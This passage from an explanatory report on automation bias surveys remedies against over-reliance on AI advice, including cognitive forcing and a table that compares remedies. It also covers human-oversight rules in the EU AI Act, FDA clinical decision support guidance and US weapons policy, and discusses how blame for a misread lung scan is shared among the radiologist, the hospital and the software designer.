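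Accountability could also push people towards the machine. In the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, some radiologists felt obliged for legal reasons to follow up flags they doubted. If a hospital investigates only cases where a doctor overruled the software, its doctors have a reason to stop overruling it.

In Skitka's experiment, a partner helped no more with commission errors than with omission errors. Both people saw the same instructions from the same aid. A colleague who did not see the machine's output would be more independent but would have to repeat the whole task.

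Software can instead require people to think before it lets them accept its advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions online with 199 people, who replaced ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these versions than when they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away.

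Participants still followed many of the machine's wrong suggestions, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. For employers, this means the staff who most need to slow down may benefit least, and users who dislike a delay will look for ways around it.

### Comparing the remedies

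None of these experiments followed operators for years or measured harm to patients, so the evidence ratings below are about whether a remedy changed people's decisions in a test.

| Remedy | Error it mainly addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the cue | Attentional narrowing | Moderate for search; weak against wrong grades | A second look at every case |
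| Cues on request | Commission errors | Mixed; gains for radiologists, none for novices | About a second per image in one test |
| Graded marks and confidence displays | Commission errors, and ignoring good cues | Moderate, if the score reflects accuracy | None detected for graded marks |
| Vaguer location cues | Attentional narrowing | Weak; one experiment favoured precise marks | Some of the search time that a precise cue saves |
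| Marks on every candidate | Missing faint objects | Moderate in simple displays; untested on scans | None to slight |
| Lower threshold | Omission errors, at the price of more wrong flags | Strong for the software's own errors; weak for the effect on people | Rises steeply |
| Heatmaps and other explanations | Commission errors | Contradictory | Time to read the explanation |
| Practice with missed faults | Omission errors | Moderate; large effect in one small experiment | Training time |
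| Practice with wrong advice | Checking advice too little | Moderate; small experiments | Training time, then longer checks |
| Teaching people about both errors | Commission errors | Moderate; one experiment | A short briefing |
| "Verify" reminders | Commission errors | One experiment found no benefit | Almost none |
| Accountability for accuracy | Both omission and commission errors | Mixed | Time for extra checking |
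| A partner who sees the same cues | Both omission and commission errors | One experiment found no benefit | A second person's time |
| Cognitive forcing | Commission errors | Moderate; tested online with low stakes | A delay before each decision |

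## Legal duties and responsibility for human checking

Employers can choose most of these remedies themselves, but lawmakers and regulators have also written rules for cases where a person is supposed to catch a machine's errors.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. This legal category includes many systems for hiring, lending and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

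The European Commission's *Article 14* puts the main duty on the provider, the company that brings the system to market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital), or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

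Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable operators to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't limit how often operators may follow wrong output or require anyone to measure this. A provider might therefore try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. However, if the provider's own tests showed that radiologists accepted most wrong flags, it would struggle to argue that they could oversee the software effectively.

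The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. As with strike approvals, the second check adds little if both people defer to the system's match.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, they will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

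A company that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to medical devices and certain other products where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

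Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to regulate a program as a medical device, it considers whether a clinician can realistically check the program's advice. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not legally binding.

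Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so CAD software is regulated as a device even if its manufacturer promises that a radiologist will check its marks. The FDA is more lenient with software that works only from the radiologist's written findings. It generally doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if such a program drafts a summary and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to review.

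Automation bias comes under the fourth criterion, which requires that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data it uses, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. It also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

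The FDA reasons that software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may escape enforcement, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) also classify an alarm that warns of stroke or sepsis as a device in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

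The law firm Covington objects in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples help only with extreme cases. Faruq and Deoras also classify software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, which suggests that the term isn't limited to decisions that must be made within minutes.

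Another law firm's commentary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single engineering paper from 2004. Much stronger medical evidence now exists, including the mammography experiments, so the concern is sound. The evidence that urgency makes the bias worse is weaker, and Aubreville's pathology experiment only partly supported that idea.

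The FDA has also dropped its earlier concern that clinicians may rely too heavily on software that offers only one recommendation, according to RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*. It now generally won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The concern had some support, since the experiments pooled by Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people cope worse with failures when a machine selects the action for them.

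### US policy on weapons

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for reviewing a target.

The directive also allows weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action. Many of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt, and give trained operators controls they can readily understand. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

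These rules apply to weapon systems, but they may not cover separate software that only suggests targets for people to review, where automation bias is most likely to matter.

### What a required human check can achieve

A duty to be aware of automation bias requires people to resist an effect they may not notice. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe an experiment in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading influence, yet in interviews the clinicians denied that it had misled them. A radiologist can know a lot about automation bias and still believe that her reading of a particular scan was independent. Warnings alone also had little effect in the training experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

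People who are warned about automation bias often can't change the conditions that cause their errors. For example, a radiologist uses a display designed by the AI system's provider, and the hospital decides how many scans she reads in a day. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the EU AI Act's division of duties between providers and deployers doesn't match these causes.

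Requiring a human check can also shift blame to the operator without giving her much control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Janhonen and colleagues describe how this can happen in a hospital when a company sells software as decision support, but the software is too complex for any clinician to assess its advice in the time available. A clinician under pressure to work quickly accepts the advice, so the software in effect makes the decision.

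Operators may also have good reason not to use their right to disagree. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts reoffending. Many doubted its reliability but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns against treating human oversight as a cure-all.

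Human review can still be valuable when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy. The patient can't walk properly even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs, but the program has no record of the stairs. A nurse who asks about the patient's home can prevent a bad discharge, even if she can't tell how the program produced its recommendation.

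A person with authority to stop the system can also limit the damage from a fault she didn't catch at first. If a software update suddenly halves the number of flags, a radiologist may notice the change over a week, even if she missed the problem on each individual scan. A patient can also ask her to explain and reconsider a decision. These benefits depend on her employer giving her the time, information and authority to act.

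### Who is to blame for a misread scan

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias in *Philosophy & Technology*. An operator shows weak automation bias by acting on a cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias by doing so despite being aware of that evidence.

In one of their examples, software labels a nodule on a lung scan as benign. The nodule has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked heavily, both of which normally call for further investigation. The radiologist discharges the patient without follow-up, and the nodule turns out to be cancer. She showed weak automation bias if she never looked at the edges or the smoking history, and strong automation bias if she noticed both but still deferred to the software.

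Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence, because the clinician ought to have checked the available evidence. But they count evidence as available only if someone with her expertise could have recognised it with reasonable effort. If the hospital gave her 20 seconds per scan and kept the smoking history in a separate system, her mistake may not be automation bias. They argue similarly about the reported use of Lavender: if analysts had no time to verify its output, the resulting deaths are better described as the result of wrongful use of the system.

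The table applies the distinction to the scan. It concerns moral responsibility, and legal liability would depend on the country.

| What happened | Radiologist | Hospital | Software designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had time to check but didn't (weak bias) | Negligent | Shares the blame if it knew that staff skipped checks and did nothing | Shares the blame if the display discouraged checking |
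| She saw the warning signs and deferred (strong bias) | To blame if the signs still justified follow-up | Shares the blame if it penalised disagreement | Shares the blame if it overstated the software's accuracy |
| She had no realistic chance to check | Little or no blame | Mainly to blame if it set the workload | Shares the blame if the design hid the evidence |
| She checked properly and found nothing wrong | Not to blame | To blame only if it ignored known faults | To blame if it should have found or disclosed the fault |

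The second row is the hardest to judge. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias undermines both the operator's autonomy and her duty to exercise judgement. A patient is owed reasons that concern his own case, such as the shape of the nodule. The software's usual accuracy is not a sufficient reason by itself, because the hospital put a person there to question the software. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a harmful mistake made through this kind of deference more troubling than the same mistake by a machine that people had openly authorised to decide alone.

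But the software's record can also be evidence about this patient. Suppose the edges and the smoking history put the chance of cancer at 40%. The software labels 95% of harmless nodules benign, but also 10% of cancers, and its errors are independent of the signs the radiologist noticed. By Bayes' rule, its "benign" label lowers the chance to about 7%. She can therefore reasonably believe the nodule is probably harmless.

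She would still be wrong to discharge the patient. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, she should order a follow-up whenever the chance of cancer is above about 2%. But if the software called only 1% of cancers benign, the chance of cancer would fall to about 0.7%, and discharge would be reasonable even if this patient later turned out to have cancer. She is therefore not blameworthy merely because she saw contrary evidence and followed the machine.

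Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at a task they can't verify. But they argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, even if the operator defers because she lacks confidence in her own judgement. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but defers to software that he knows was trained on too few such applicants. The software's good general record does not remove his specific reason to doubt it in this case. The same would be true of a radiologist who knew that the software often mislabels spiky nodules.

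They are less convincing when they use outcomes to identify excessive trust. They count the harmful reversals in Aubreville's experiment as strong automation bias, but the same willingness to defer to the AI also led to helpful reversals. We can't tell from one bad result that an expert gave the AI too much weight.

They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% when an AI recommended it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. People will evidently act against their own assessment on an AI's advice, but whether they should depends on how good the advice is.

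An investigator assigning blame for the scan would need to know what the radiologist opened, how long she had, what the provider had told the hospital about the software's errors, and what happened to colleagues who overruled it. A record showing only that she accepted the label would be the same in all four rows of the table.
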